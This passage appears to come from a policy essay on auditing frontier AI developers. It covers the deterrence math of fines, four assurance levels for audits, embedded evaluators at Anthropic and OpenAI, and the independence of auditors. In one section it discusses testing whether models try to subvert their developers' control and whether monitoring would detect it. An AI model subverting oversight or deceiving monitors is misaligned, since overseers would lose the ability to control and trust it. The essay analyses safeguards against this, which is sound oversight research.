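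In all of these cases, the claim was that a system could do something or was already doing it, and an inspector could have checked by asking to watch the system work. The cases also protected investors and clients. A company that understated a dangerous ability to a safety regulator might not mislead any investor, so securities law would be a less reliable remedy.

### When a false statement still pays

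A fine deters only if the company expects to lose more than it gains by misleading people. According to the SEC, Citadel Securities returned $5.2 million of gains and paid a $16 million penalty and more than $1.4 million in interest in its 2017 settlement over the FastFill and SmartProvide algorithms.

Leave the interest aside and let *p* be the chance of being caught. A firm that escapes keeps the gain, *G*. A firm that is caught gives the gain back and pays the penalty, *F*. Its expected profit is

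(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *F*

which falls to zero when *p* = *G* / (*G* + *F*). With Citadel's figures, that is 5.2 / 21.2, or about 25 per cent. A firm that cared only about money and thought its chance of being caught was one in five would expect to come out ahead.

Delay weakens deterrence. The SEC's order against Citadel Securities came about eight years after the middle of the period in which the firm misled its clients. If the firm could earn 8 per cent a year in the meantime, the $22.6 million it paid, including interest, would be worth about $12.2 million at the outset. On these figures, the firm could expect to profit from its $5.2 million gain unless the chance of being caught was at least 5.2 / 12.2, or about 43 per cent.

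This calculation concerns incentives, not what Citadel Securities intended. It leaves out legal costs and lost customers, which can exceed the fine, and it treats the firm as one decision-maker. An employee who gets a bonus for the gain and leaves before the penalty arrives has different incentives, which is one reason to have individuals sign attestations.

The fines in the US AI laws look small compared with what a developer could gain from a false statement. Suppose a false statement lets a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $100 million, which no law makes it return. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, so the false statement would pay even if the developer were certain to be caught. Under the House bill, the fines for 30 days of violation could reach $30 million, still less than the gain. The EU could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of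 €20 billion up to €600 million. If the gain were €100 million, the expected fine would exceed it once the chance of being caught passed about 17 per cent, provided the Commission imposed the maximum.

Regulators have other ways to make false statements less profitable. In serious cases the AI Office can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which takes away future gains. Regulators can also raise the chance of being caught. With a 10 per cent chance, the penalty in Citadel's case would have had to be nine times the gain, or about $47 million, but with a 50 per cent chance a penalty equal to the gain would have been enough.

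### Four levels of assurance

Independent assessors raise that chance, but how much depends on what they can see. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit would know how much to rely on it.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What it can find | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
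| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, sample logs, computing records, interviews across departments | Negligence, selective results, practice that departs from policy | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | White-box access and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
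| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In the trading cases, auditors working at AAL-2, who compare a firm's policies with its practice, could have found that Barclays was not running its weekly surveillance reports. They would have been less likely to find ITG's secret desk. Auditors at AAL-3 could have demanded the access records for every live order feed, including any the firm had not mentioned.

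Auditors at AAL-1 accept most of what the company tells them without verifying it. A signed attestation matters more at this level than at higher ones because it supplies much of the evidence. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and standardising the methods. They gave tentative dates in 2027 for the two higher levels, also conditional on early investment. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, but even several million dollars a year is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

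### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Both companies have since given assessors access, on quite different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. These terms improve on those for METR's review of the August risk report, which Anthropic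 could have blocked entirely. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor | Team and time | Access | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Employee-like, including internal tools | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
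| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
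| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, safety case documents | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

OpenAI's arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called it much more restrictive than promised, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access "is not comparable to" an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to invite them,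 and hopes the pilot leads to the access Altman described.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, because a company's staff may use its most capable model for months before the public can. Transluce's complete report, including the unpublished results, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a regulator should receive it too.

Redaction is easier to justify, since some evidence would help rivals or criminals, but it can remove much of a report's substance, as it did with METR's October study of research speed at Anthropic. METR had a right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's similar right to explain the limits of its work. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely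 because it is unfavourable.

Apollo has a useful rule for interviews with OpenAI employees. If an employee tells the assessors something they cannot establish another way, they ask OpenAI to attest formally that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may publish the refusal. This prevents employees' remarks from being passed off as Apollo's findings, and OpenAI cannot disown what its staff said without readers noticing. The drawback is that an employee with something damaging to report knows the company will probably hear about it.

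Delays also have a legitimate purpose. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. This makes sense when an assessor discovers a new way to bypass a filter. But developers now release new models every few weeks, so after a three-month delay the public might read about a model the company had already replaced. A regulator could allow the delay in publication but still require the assessor to report to the regulator immediately.

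Apollo also proposes to organise such work around specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends assessments that verify or falsify what a developer says about safety. At OpenAI its team will examine four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not draw out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
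4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

Claim 3 is the most like an ordinary audit question, because the assessors can search records for an attempt. One clear case would refute the claim, but a search that finds none is only as reliable as the monitors' records. Claim 2 is a limit claim about the tests' power to elicit bad behaviour, and Apollo will need to say how hard it tried to elicit it.

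### The limits of invited assessors

An AI company can end an arrangement that it entered voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors.

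This judgment of METR's work goes too far. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports, which a captive assessor probably would not have done. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It can tell the public that a claim is unsupported, but it depends on others to act. A company that disliked METR's findings could decline to invite it back, and a less principled assessor would keep that in mind while writing.

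### Compulsory audits

Some lawmakers want to make independent audits mandatory. In July 2026 Illinois adopted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most capable models. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Until then, much of the independent scrutiny in the United States will depend on developers inviting outsiders to examine their systems.

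The House bill would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would see unredacted records, and a lead auditor would sign the report. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. This kind of audit can establish that a developer followed its framework, but a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

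The very largest developers would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The assessor would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. A named official at the assessor would certify that the report was accurate and omitted nothing material, and that the assessor was qualified and had no conflicts of interest.

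An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions. It would keep the licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The assessor would therefore have a strong commercial reason to report weaknesses in writing. Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, but this standard is vague, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a model met it.

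### Who should choose and pay the checker

Under the House bill, developers would still choose and pay their assessors, an arrangement other industries have had trouble with. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for consulting, and Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal.

The best evidence on alternatives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. In a two-year experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid the auditors from a central fund and sent other people to repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met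 the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of payment mattered. An inspector can also settle a dispute about a chimney by measuring it again, but cannot always do the same with a risk assessment. Still, a regulator could copy all three changes for AI by collecting a levy from developers, assigning the assessors itself and repeating part of their tests. Brundage and colleagues want research on ways to avoid "auditee pays" models by the end of 2026, and would require outside payment at AAL-3.

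Assessors working inside the companies currently have different arrangements with them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. METR has received model access and free usage from several developers. An assessor that refuses fees avoids one conflict of interest but still depends on donors for money and on the company for access. Goodfire has another kind of tie to OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

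Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. To keep every client under 15 per cent, an AI auditor would need at least seven clients paying equal fees, and few companies develop frontier models. Auditors could take on other work, but consulting for the same developers would create the conflict of interest Andersen had when it both audited Enron and consulted for it.

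Expertise is also scarce, and many of the people who understand these models well have worked for a leading developer and hold its shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members own them if they disclosed it. A recent employee could also do a narrow technical job under supervision. These compromises are sensible while the field is small, as long as readers of the audit can see them.

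Public inspectors would solve the problem of authority because they can have a legal right to enter a company's premises. They also don't lose income when a company dislikes a report, and they can compare what several developers have told them. But their agencies would have to compete for the same scarce experts while paying government salaries. Inspectors may also fail to use their power to request records, as when the SEC repeatedly failed to check Madoff's trades.

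Independent checkers can also be captured by the firms they inspect. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the audits of US listed companies. Former board staff who had joined the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG staff revised their work on those audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019. Similarly, an inspector of AI systems who took a job with a developer could give it a confidential list of test tasks.

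Public inspectors and private assessors have different weaknesses, so a regulator can use one to check the other. It could hire private experts for the long technical work and keep a small staff of its own to choose those experts and repeat a tenth of their tests. It could also write new test tasks whenever someone who knew the old ones left to work for a developer.
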